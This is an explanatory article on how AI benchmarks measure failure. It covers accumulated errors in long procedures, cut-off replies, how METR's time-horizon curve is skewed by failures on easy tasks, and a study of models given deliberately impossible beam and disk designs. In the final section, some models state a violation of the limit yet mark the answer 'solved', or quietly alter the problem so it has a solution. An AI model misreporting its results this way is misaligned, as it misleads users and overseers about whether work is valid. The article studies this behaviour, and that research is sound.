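| 50 | 67% | 19% |

With the threshold, almost no short tasks fail, but success falls quickly once tasks get longer. This pattern is closer to what Apple saw with Claude than the steady decline in the last column is. Raju and Netrapalli report that a model with independent slips fits their data badly.

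If the threshold formula is right, errors of this kind can't produce a floor on short tasks. Independent slips can't either, because an error rate of 2% at *c* = 5 would drop to 0.4% at *c* = 1. A steady 2% at *c* = 5 and below would need another cause, such as a faulty question, a scorer that misreads replies, or a lapse rate that does not depend on length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.) The tasks included reversing a list, adding and multiplying long numbers, and the Tower of Hanoi. The formula fitted most of the results well.

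The main exception for short tasks was list reversal, where Gemini 2.5 Flash made more mistakes on short lists than the formula predicts. A floor would show up on short tasks like these, and the formula has no term for one. Raju and Netrapalli do not say what caused the extra mistakes, but they suggest that a better version might replace *c* with *c* + *d*, with *d* as a third number to estimate. That would allow errors on very short tasks, but the error rate would still increase with length. With *r* = 0.001 and *q* = 2, for example, a *d* of 16 gives an error rate of 2% as *c* approaches zero and 10% at *c* = 5.

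A good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli chose the normal distribution for simplicity. They also assumed that the errors from different tokens push in the same direction, so that the standard deviation grows in proportion to *c*. If the errors partly cancelled, it would grow with the square root of *c*, and a model with that assumption fits about equally well. They prefer the first assumption because it gives values of *q* that are easier to interpret. In one task, where each answer was a whole number from −9 to 9, *q* for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 13.9 under the first assumption and 53 under the second.

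Even the preferred values are sometimes hard to interpret. In binary addition, each digit is 0 or 1, so only one wrong digit is possible at each position, but the estimate of *q* for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.5. The model may make other kinds of errors while reasoning, before it writes the digits. Still, it is safer to use the formula to describe how accuracy falls than to explain what happens inside the model.

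### Changing the procedure

Raju and Netrapalli's version of the Tower of Hanoi removes the need for planning. The model has to list the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle, and the prompt gives rules for working out each move. To find which disk moves at move *n*, the model writes *n* in binary and locates the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Another rule gives the peg. The disks carry random numbers so that the model can't reproduce a memorised solution.

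Accuracy still fell as the list grew longer. According to the fitted curves, half of the replies contained a mistake at about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the decline to accumulated error rather than a failure of reasoning.

The experimental result agrees with Apple's, since the models in both studies failed even when given the method. But Shojaee and colleagues count following a long procedure without mistakes as part of reasoning, while Raju and Netrapalli treat it as execution.

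Accumulated error might also explain why Claude went wrong so early in the eight-disk puzzle. A reasoning model works through the puzzle before it writes its final list of moves, and it probably writes more for a larger puzzle, so it would have more irrelevant text to ignore by move 40 of the answer. Neither team tested this, and Apple's finding that models wrote less reasoning near the collapse may be evidence against it.

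Comparing the two studies also shows how much the wording of the puzzle matters. In Apple's study, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles that needed 255 moves, while Raju and Netrapalli's curve for the same model gives a success rate below 2% at 127 moves. The random labels, the unusual rule, or both seem to have made the task much harder, although the rule was meant to spare the model any reasoning.

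Changing the procedure had the opposite effect. In their conference slides, Raju and Netrapalli give an example of a typical mistake. Asked for 9,627,541,239 + 2,928,938,366, a model answered 12,556,479,065, swapping the neighbouring digits 6 and 0 in the correct sum, 12,556,479,605.

When the prompt simply asked for a sum, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results did not follow the formula at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, so they wrote a prompt that never mentions addition and prescribes seven steps. The model splits each number into digits, reverses the two lists, pairs the digits, adds each pair, deals with the carries, reverses the result and joins it into a number. With this prompt, the model's accuracy followed the formula's curve. This supports their suspicion but does not prove it, since they did not observe which methods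 the model had used with the ordinary prompt.

The prescribed steps also reduced errors for the other two models. For sums of two 20-digit numbers, fitted accuracy rises from about 50% to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 45% to 95% for DeepSeek-R1.

Raju and Netrapalli designed one prompt to reduce errors. If a model errs because it confuses one digit with another, labeling each digit should help it find the right one. They tested this on multiplication by 7,869. The ordinary prompt asked the model to multiply digit by digit, add zeros for the place value, and sum the results. The new prompt labeled each digit with a power of *x* by turning each number into a polynomial, so that 7,869 became 9 + 6*x* + 8*x*² + 7*x*³. The model multiplied the polynomials and then converted the result back into a number.

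The estimated noise rate *r* for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. The fitted curves give these approximate accuracies:

| Model and prompt | 10-digit number | 20-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary | 32% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary | 72% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, polynomial | 97% | 35% |

With the polynomial prompt, the weaker model overtook the stronger one, but the experiment does not show that the labels were responsible. The prompt also told the model to check its conversions carefully and to write each coefficient on its own line, and it replaced the sum of several very long numbers with many small sums of at most four products. Testing a prompt with the same small sums but no labels would show how much the labels contribute.

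A swapped digit or an illegal move is a real mistake, not the result of faulty scoring or a faulty question. But the error rate also depends on the procedure the model uses. A different procedure can cut it sharply, and a model that is allowed to write and run a program can avoid most of the errors. An evaluator can correctly report that Gemini 2.5 Flash gets two thirds of these ten-digit multiplications wrong with the ordinary prompt, but would be wrong to report that it cannot multiply ten-digit numbers.

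### Counting replies that were cut off

Raju and Netrapalli left out 2,684 of the 203,019 replies (1.3%) because their program could not read them. This hardly affects a curve that falls from 100% to zero, but it could change a floor of 1% or 2%, depending on whether the missing replies were wrong, badly formatted or cut off by the output limit.

In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) separately count replies that hit the output limit. They gave 150 competition problems from MATH and 150 science questions from ARC-Challenge to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, with reasoning mode switched off. Before judging whether each answer was right, they recorded whether the reply had reached the limit and whether it contained a final answer. The prompts asked for the final answer after the working, so a reply that reached the limit usually didn't include one.

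| Models and test | Output limit | Replies | Cut off without a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH | 2,048 tokens | 450 | 49 (10.9%) |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 2,048 tokens | 300 | 5 (1.7%) |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 8,192 tokens | 300 | 0 |
| Qwen and DeepSeek, ARC-Challenge | 2,048 tokens | 750 | 0 |

The same limit lowered the Qwen models' scores by almost 11 percentage points on MATH but did not lower them on ARC-Challenge. An evaluator who checked the limit only on ARC-Challenge's science questions would have thought it harmless. Equal limits are also less fair to models that write longer solutions.

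Some replies that hit the output limit would have been correct with more tokens, but others would not. When Yang and Hou gave the DeepSeek models 8,192 tokens, three of the five unfinished replies became correct and two became wrong. They did not rerun the Qwen models on MATH with the higher limit, so we don't know how many of the 49 replies would have been correct. A count of zero in 300 replies is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

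The scoring method also affected the comparison between the two groups. With a rule-based scorer, the DeepSeek models were 7.9 points behind the Qwen models on MATH at the lower limit. After three language models re-checked suspicious replies, the DeepSeek models were 6.9 points ahead. But the re-check covered 93% of the DeepSeek replies that the rules had not marked correct and only 31% of the Qwen ones, partly because the full text of the Qwen replies was no longer available. Yang and Hou therefore do not present the new ranking as the true one. Scoring did not affect the counts of unfinished replies, which were complete before it began.

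## Failures on very short tasks in METR's time-horizon measurements

A few failures on easy tasks can also distort an estimate of how well a model does on hard ones. METR, a research nonprofit, had this problem with its time-horizon measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measurement, defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks that the model can complete a given share of the time, usually half. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

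The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 in a version called Time Horizon 1.1. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. Of the 228 tasks, 66 are very short ones from a set called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), which METR wrote to measure models from before 2023. Another 157 come from HCAST, and five are long AI research problems from RE-Bench. Models typically attempt each task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

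### A curve with no lapse rate

METR fits a curve to each model's results. Alexander Barry of METR gives the formula in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note from March 2026:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula is the same as

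*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

For a very short task, *t*/*h* is tiny, and the predicted failure rate is almost exactly (*t*/*h*)^β. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 1, the formula predicts failure on 0.14% of one-minute tasks and 0.01% of five-second ones. The predicted rate approaches zero as tasks get shorter.

This is the psychometric function with the guess rate γ and the lapse rate λ both set to zero. A lapse rate of zero is hard to defend because, as Barry points out, models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy.

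The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon. That is a quarter of *h* when β is 1 and a tenth of *h* when β is 0.6, so a flatter curve (smaller β) puts the two horizons further apart.

### What one easy failure costs

METR's software chooses the *h* and β that make the model's actual results as probable as possible. Each attempt adds a cost, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to what happened, and the software looks for the lowest total. (Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight.)

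On a task where the curve predicts a 99.99% chance of success, a success adds about 0.0001 to the log loss and a failure adds 9.2. A failure adds only 0.69 on a task where the curve predicts even odds, so one failure on a trivial task adds as much loss as about 13 failures near the horizon.

Less extreme failures can also matter. Barry gives the example of a model that succeeds on 90% of attempts at tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%. The average log loss per attempt is then 0.69, about the same as if the curve had predicted 50% every time.

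The software can reduce this penalty only by changing *h* or β. A much lower *h* would make the failures on easy tasks less surprising, but it would also make the model's successes on long tasks very unlikely. Lowering β usually gives a smaller total penalty. It flattens the curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks from near certainty to about 98%.

One remedy is to cap the predicted success rate. Barry tried multiplying the whole curve by 0.995, which amounts to a lapse rate of 0.5%. A failure where the old curve predicted 99.99% success then adds 5.3 to the log loss instead of 9.2. That is still a large penalty, but it can't grow much on even shorter tasks, so flattening the slope improves the fit less.

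### Better results and a shorter horizon

To see how much failures on short tasks mattered, Barry used the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured by 20 March 2026. Barry changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success and fitted the curve again. The model's record was now strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

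The two curves make this less mysterious. The horizons imply a slope of about 0.6 for the real results and about 1 for the edited ones, which gives these predicted success rates:

| Human time | Real results | Edited results |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 69% |
| 6 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
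| 24 hours | 40% | 27% |

With the real results, failures on very short tasks lower the short end of the fitted curve and make it shallow. The curve must also fit the model's results on tasks of several hours, and a shallow curve that passes through 60% at six hours doesn't fall to 50% until 12 hours.

Without the failures on easy tasks, a steeper curve fits better. The results on tasks of several hours haven't changed, so the curve pivots around them, rising on the left and falling on the right. The 80% point is left of the pivot and moves towards longer tasks, while the 50% point is right of it and moves towards shorter ones.

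A large set of day-long tasks should prevent this, because the two curves differ by 13 percentage points at 24 hours and the results would show which is closer. But Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. The long-task end of the curve is therefore mostly extrapolated from the slope, which depends partly on failures on easy tasks. Barry found a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, probably because its time horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

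The test shows that results on tasks of a few minutes can change an estimate about tasks of half a day by a quarter, from 12 hours to nine. Nine hours is not a corrected figure, however, because the edit removed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes, including any that reflected a real lack of skill, and the 12-hour estimate has other problems.

METR had already seen the same distortion from another source. Until 3 March 2026, its software penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For weak models, whose 50% point falls among the suite's shortest tasks, the mistake had tended to make the horizon too short instead.

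These effects are moderate compared with the measurement's other uncertainties. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the suite has few tasks for the wide range it covers. The choice of tasks can also change the horizon more than the easy failures do. When Barry dropped the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of RE-Bench tasks on which the model had done very well.

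### Curves that tolerate a few failures

Barry also fitted other curves to the unedited results. Some have thicker tails, so they allow for more failures on tasks far shorter than the horizon. A Cauchy curve, for example, predicts a failure rate of about 1 in 29 where the logistic curve with the same slope predicts 1 in 10,000. The Weibull curve, from survival analysis, treats a failure as a death that can occur at any point along the task. Barry also tried minimising squared errors, where each failure adds at most 1 to the total error, and methods such as rolling averages that assume no particular formula.

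The simplest alternative keeps the logistic formula but gives every model the same slope. One model's failures on easy tasks then hardly affect its own curve, because the slope comes from all the models together. Easy tasks that most models fail can still flatten every model's curve.

The table shows four of the fits for Opus 4.6. It also gives Barry's rough correction for errors in the human times, which can also make a curve too flat. The uncorrected figures other than the 12 hours are approximate because they are worked back from the rounded percentage changes in the note.

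| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50%, corrected | 80%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 h | 1 h 17 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 h | 1 h 36 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 1 h 8 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min |

Across the methods Barry considered reasonable, estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of the alternatives to METR's own curve gave a lower 50% horizon, by up to 35%, but stayed within METR's confidence interval.

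The 99.5% ceiling had a surprisingly small effect, lowering the 50% horizon by less than an hour, compared with three hours when Barry removed the failures themselves. This is probably because a 0.5% failure rate is too low. If Opus 4.6 fails 3% of the tasks that a steep curve predicts it will almost certainly complete, the ceiling leaves most of those failures unexplained. Barry based the 0.5% figure on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, without considering the exact value carefully. Nobody knows whether models fail such tasks at the same rate as people.

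Barry tested each curve's predictions by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the results on the missing family. The shared slope did best on squared error and log-likelihood. The plain logistic, the version with a ceiling, the Weibull curve and a locally fitted line were about equally good, so these scores give little reason to prefer a curve with a ceiling to one without. A difference between 99.5% and 99.9% would be hard to see in the scores anyway, because it concerns a handful of attempts.

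Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, repeated this kind of comparison on the same 228 tasks and 26 models. The shared slope predicted better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. They then let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, which further improved the point estimates of all 12 measures. In their fit, difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, and it rises fairly steadily for shorter and longer tasks.

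That matters for Barry's test because the 15-minute cut-off falls in the middle of the flat stretch. A ten-minute task is about as hard for a model as a half-hour one, so some of the failures that Barry removed may have been ordinary failures on fairly hard tasks. But this explanation is limited, because the flat stretch mainly changed the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

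### Where the curve levels off

Researchers can also estimate the ceiling from the data instead of choosing it. One outside reanalysis of METR's original results fitted the top and bottom levels of the curve as well as its midpoint and slope. Without the SWAA tasks, the curve levelled off at a success rate of 0.7 for the shortest tasks. Taken literally, that would be an error floor of 30%.

The person who ran the fit thought it looked terrible. A language model had done the work, and the person had checked only that the output seemed consistent and reasonable. Without the SWAA tasks, the data included almost no tasks under a minute, so the fitted top of the curve could fall nearly anywhere. Restoring those tasks raised it from 0.7 to slightly above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The data were also averages over many models, some of them weak, so 0.7 would not have been the ceiling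 of any particular model.

The ceiling matters most for high reliability. Some work is worth handing to a model only if it succeeds 98% or 99% of the time, and users want to know how long a task can be before reliability falls below that level. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR explains why the suite can't measure this. If 2% of the tasks at every length are broken, even a perfect model succeeds on only 98% of tasks at any length. The 99% horizon is the longest task length at which a model still succeeds 99% of the time, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

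METR's two-parameter curve would conceal this. The curve always approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter, so its 99% horizon is always greater than zero. That horizon equals *h* × (1/99)^(1/β). For the two Opus 4.6 curves above, it is 20 seconds with the real results and about five and a half minutes with the edited ones. The sixteenfold difference comes entirely from the results on tasks under 15 minutes.

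METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Kwa estimates that doing so would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. Even the 80% horizon depends on how the curve fits at other task lengths. Kwa notes that doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve. This is the reverse of what happened to Opus 4.6.

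### What might cause the easy failures

In the note, Barry treats the failures on easy tasks as a curve-fitting problem and doesn't trace them to a cause. Other evidence from METR narrows the possible causes somewhat.

Barry reports that leaving out SWAA, whose tasks take a few seconds, changed the horizons by less than 10%. If mistakes on those tasks caused most of the distortion, removing them should have had a larger effect. The failures that matter most are more likely to be on HCAST tasks of roughly 1 to 15 minutes.

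Failures also tend to concentrate on particular tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed for 83% of model-task pairs. The figure would have been about 60% if attempts were independent and succeeded at the rates the shared-slope curve predicts. These figures cover tasks of every length, so the pattern on short tasks alone could be different.

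A comparison in Barry's note shows the same pattern. Of the 29 public tasks that come from HCAST or SWAA, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 27 on every attempt and failed the other two on every attempt. At six attempts per task, the 27 tasks account for 162 attempts without a failure. That would happen only about 4% of the time if the random lapse rate were 2%, but 44% of the time if it were 0.5%. The results are therefore compatible with Barry's ceiling but not with frequent random lapses.

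Consistent failure can mean that a task is broken or that the model has a real weakness, and the two public tasks may be one of each. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on "symbolic_regression/level_2", but Opus 4.6 passed it on 83% of attempts, so the task was evidently solvable. Both models scored 0% on "which_does_worse", so that is the one to inspect for a fault.

METR's procedure guards against unclear instructions and missing requirements, which spoiled many tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. People generally get the same instructions and scorer as the models, so if several of them pass, the instructions must be sufficient. But Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no valid human measurement, in some cases because too few people succeeded, and for those tasks METR relies on an expert's estimate of the time. Many of them are long, since METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take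 eight hours or more, but about 40 shorter tasks also lack this check.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the 1.1 release, reports that METR removed flawed tasks from the suite when it added the new ones. Kwa considers the SWAA tasks lower in quality than some easy benchmarks such as GSM8K, which also has flawed questions.

The harness can fail too. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks and adjust its scaffold to deal with "spurious failures". They often have to restart the main runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens, and reviewers examine suspected cheating and re-score those runs where necessary. These checks should catch a fault that affects many runs. A fault that spoils a single attempt at a five-minute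 task would be easier to miss, and by the arithmetic above it could have a large effect on the measured time horizon.

Finally, some tasks listed as short may take longer than their labels suggest. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task listed at ten minutes might really take 40, but a model that fails it is counted as failing a short task. These errors flatten the curve, just as real lapses do, so its shape can't show which is responsible. After Barry's correction for noisy times, the 50% estimates from the four curves in the table differed by only about an hour. The correction is very uncertain because it adds noise to the times, measures the effect, and extrapolates back to zero noise.

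The evidence suggests that failures on very short tasks come mainly from particular tasks rather than random slips. It is still unclear how many of those tasks are broken, mislabelled or hard for models, and only inspecting the failed attempts could settle this.

### The November 2026 suite

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The added tasks are far longer than the old ones and in some cases more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that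 the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example.

Adding longer tasks should reduce the distortion that affected Opus 4.6, because results beyond the model's horizon leave less to extrapolation. It would not remove the failures on easy tasks, which a logistic fit penalizes more heavily as models improve. With a slope of 1, a failure on a five-minute task adds 4.7 units to the loss if the horizon is 9 hours and 6.2 if it is 40 hours. The same few faulty short tasks would therefore affect a stronger model's fitted curve more.

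People have to judge the results of the open-ended tasks, which is another possible source of apparent failure. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. A 100% failure rate probably reflects a weakness in the models, but smaller differences on such tasks will depend partly on how consistently the judges score.

METR's headline finding, the speed at which horizons grow, is much less sensitive to uncertainty in human completion times than the horizon of any one model is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised individual horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one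 person's time and another's would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

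## Impossible engineering designs reported as solved

A model can also fail an item because the answer format gives it no good way to report what it found. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked models for values that could not exist, in problems about beams loaded beyond collapse and disks spun beyond their bursting speed. Unlike the unsolvable river crossings, these problems were deliberately impossible, and every reply had to include a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

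For some models, the share of missed violations stayed near 100% even when the load was 30% over the limit. That share ought to fall towards zero as the load increases, because larger violations should be easier to notice.

### Designs at a known distance from the limit

The beam rests on three supports and carries one load on each of its two spans. When the bending moment at some point reaches the strength of the steel, the beam starts to turn there like a hinge, and once enough hinges have formed it collapses. The problem gives two basic loads and a load factor that multiplies both. If the beam collapses at a factor of 1.701 and the problem gives 2.211, the load is 30% more than the beam can carry. The turbine disk bursts when it spins fast enough for all of its material to yield.

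Two solvers with different algorithms computed the limit of every design. If *c* is the limit and *d* is the stated load factor or speed, the margin is

*m* = *d*/*c* − 1

A design is valid if its margin is negative and impossible if it is positive. The main test had 20 valid and 20 impossible beams, with margins from 0.3% to 30% in either direction. It also had 18 valid and 18 impossible disks, with margins from 0.3% to 6%.

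The same generator produced the valid and impossible designs and drew their stated loads from the same range, so a model could not pick out the impossible ones by their unusually high numbers. Yang and Wang measured how well the stated number alone separated the two kinds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and got 0.48 to 0.57. The same measure had been 0.94 to 1.00 in their earlier study, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026), so a model could have spotted most of the flaws in that study without doing any mechanics.

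They also gave each model ten capability probes, which are separate, simpler questions that test whether a model has the skill an item needs. Here a probe described a beam or disk without the stated load or speed and asked only for the limit. A model passed if its error was less than half the margin of the design the probe came from. Without the probes, a missed violation could just mean that the model had miscalculated the limit.

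A model rejected a design if it answered "cannot solve" or withheld a required value. Rejecting an impossible design was correct, and rejecting a valid one was a false alarm.

### Precise limits and missed violations

The table gives the results of the main test for all 12 models with the ordinary prompt, which contained no warning that some problems were impossible.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Accepted | No answer | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | False alarms (of 38) | Probes passed (of 10) |
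|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 2 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
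| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 13 | 5 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected only one impossible beam and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected only two, yet both passed every probe and solved all 20 valid beams. Their largest error on a beam probe was about 0.014%, roughly 700 times smaller than a 10% violation. With the same prompt, Opus 5.5 rejected every impossible design, including those in a finer set that exceeded the limit by as little as 0.01%.

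GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams, but it also rejected 15 of the 20 valid ones. Most of its rejections are therefore weak evidence that it noticed anything wrong.

Yang and Wang chose the two kinds of problem because they expected the beam's limit to be easier to calculate precisely than the disk's. If poor calculation caused the misses, the models should have missed more of the disk problems, but Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did worse on the beams.

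Some misses may not be mistakes, because the ordinary prompt did not say whether its numbers were exact. If the model treats them as rounded, every impossible beam in the main test with a margin of 3% or less could be feasible. The eight beams with margins of 10% or 30% stayed impossible at every combination of rounding extremes that Yang and Wang tried, but Opus 5 accepted seven of them.

The probes were separate calls about designs near the limit, so they don't show what a model calculated when it missed a violation. Two further experiments partly show this. In one, Opus 5 could run Python. It still accepted all 20 impossible beams and 8 of the 18 disks, and in 22 of these 28 cases its own code had printed the limit, which was below the stated load or speed. In the other, the beam prompt also asked for the collapse factor. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted nine impossible beams and reported a collapse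 factor below the stated load for six of them. It returned "solved" for one beam with a limit of 1.162 and a stated load factor of 1.511.

### A violation stated beside "solved"

The clearest example is the beam that collapses at a factor of 1.701. Opus 5 wrote that the stated factor of 2.211 "exceeds the plastic collapse factor 1.701", gave a value for the beam at the point of collapse instead, and set the status to "solved". It put this explanation in the field for reasons to decline, a few lines from the status in the same structured answer.

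Yang and Wang sorted the 74 impossible designs that Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in the main test. In 27 replies, all from the two Opus models, the model stated the violation or at least printed a limit below the stated value. Another 29 replies gave answers that fitted a changed, solvable problem. The other 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit.

The prompt for the changed beam problem does not state that the hinge at the middle support, where the beam's cross-section changes, should form in the weaker of the two sections. Using the stronger section instead makes 14 of the 20 impossible beams possible. Opus 5 used the stronger section in 11 of the 19 impossible beams it accepted, but never in the 19 valid beams where the choice would have changed the answer. It could evidently apply the rule, but abandoned it when the rule left the problem without a solution,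 as if the problem had to have one.

That excuse applies to only some of the misses. Six beams were impossible with either section, and Opus 5 accepted five of them even though it stated the violation each time.

A text-matching program sorted the replies, and no human checked the results. GPT-6.1-Sol agreed with the program on 83 of 94 sampled replies, without seeing the program's labels or the name of the model that wrote each reply. It found a stated violation in all 38 sampled replies where the program had found one, but in six of these it identified the model's preferred limit as the one for the stronger section. This left the agreement just short of the standard Yang and Wang had set beforehand.

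### One status for four answers

Each beam problem has four unknowns: the load factor at which the first hinge forms, where it forms, the largest factor the beam can withstand under repeated loading, and the bending moment left at the middle support after the beam has been loaded to the stated factor and unloaded again. Only the fourth depends on the stated factor, so it is the only one with no correct answer when the beam is impossible.

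The form had a single status for all four parts. The prompt told the model to choose "cannot solve" if it "cannot give a valid answer", and to leave all the answers empty. A model that had solved three parts and found the fourth impossible had to either discard three good answers or submit a bad one under "solved". "Cannot solve" also sounds like an admission of failure, even when the model has correctly proved that no solution exists.

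Opus 5.5 faced the same difficulty but made the opposite choice. For a beam only 0.01% beyond collapse, it worked out the first three parts, explained that the form allowed only one status, and chose "cannot solve". The form therefore made it awkward, but not impossible, to reject a design.

### Changing the prompt on the original beams

Yang and Wang then tested several changes to the prompt on the same 40 beams. The table shows how many of the 20 impossible beams each model rejected, with missing replies in brackets. Neither model rejected any of the 20 valid beams in these runs.

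| Prompt | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1 | 2 (5) |
| Weaker-section rule stated | 4 | 1 (9) |
| *Run together:* original text | 0 | 1 (9) |
| Rule stated and data declared exact | 5 | 3 (10) |
| *Run together:* ordinary wording | 3 | 0 (7) |
| New wording for when to decline | 10 | 6 (8) |
| A separate status for each answer | 14 | 7 (9) |

Stating both missing assumptions in the prompt helped little. Opus 5 stopped using the stronger section but still accepted 15 impossible beams, and in 13 of those replies it stated that the load could not be reached. Ambiguity in the problem is therefore not the main cause. The rise from zero to five rejections is also hard to distinguish from chance, since four runs of the unchanged prompt gave one, two, three and zero.

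Changing the wording of the decline rule made a larger difference. The new version required "cannot solve" if "any requested quantity has no valid value", which made clear what to do when one of four answers was missing. With this wording, Opus 5's rejections rose from 3 to 10 (*P* = 0.016).

A separate status for each answer let the model decline the impossible part and keep the rest. Opus 5 rejected 14 beams this way, each time declining only the fourth answer and getting the other three right. That was four more rejections than with the new wording alone, a difference that could be chance (*P* = 0.22). In five of the six beams it still accepted, it stated the violation and then marked the impossible value as solved, even though it could have declined that value alone.

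In the earlier study, Yang and Wang used the label "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked four models from one provider to name and explain the defect. With this prompt, three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

A prompt that penalised mistakes also led some models to reject valid designs. It gave one point for a correct answer, zero for "cannot solve" and minus nine for a wrong answer. With this prompt, Opus 5 rejected 7 impossible beams, up from 1, and 18 impossible disks, up from 9, without rejecting any valid designs. Haiku 5.5 rejected 18 of the impossible beams but also 16 of the 20 valid ones. When it gave reasons for rejecting valid designs, it mostly cited uncertainty or the penalty rather than a flaw in the design.

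### Whether models were protecting their good answers

If Opus 5 accepted impossible beams to avoid losing three valid answers, it should reject more of them when fewer valid answers are at stake. Yang and Wang tested this on 40 new beams, half of them 10% or 30% beyond collapse. In each prompt, they asked for the impossible value along with three, one or none of the valid ones, stated the weaker-section rule, and said the data were exact.

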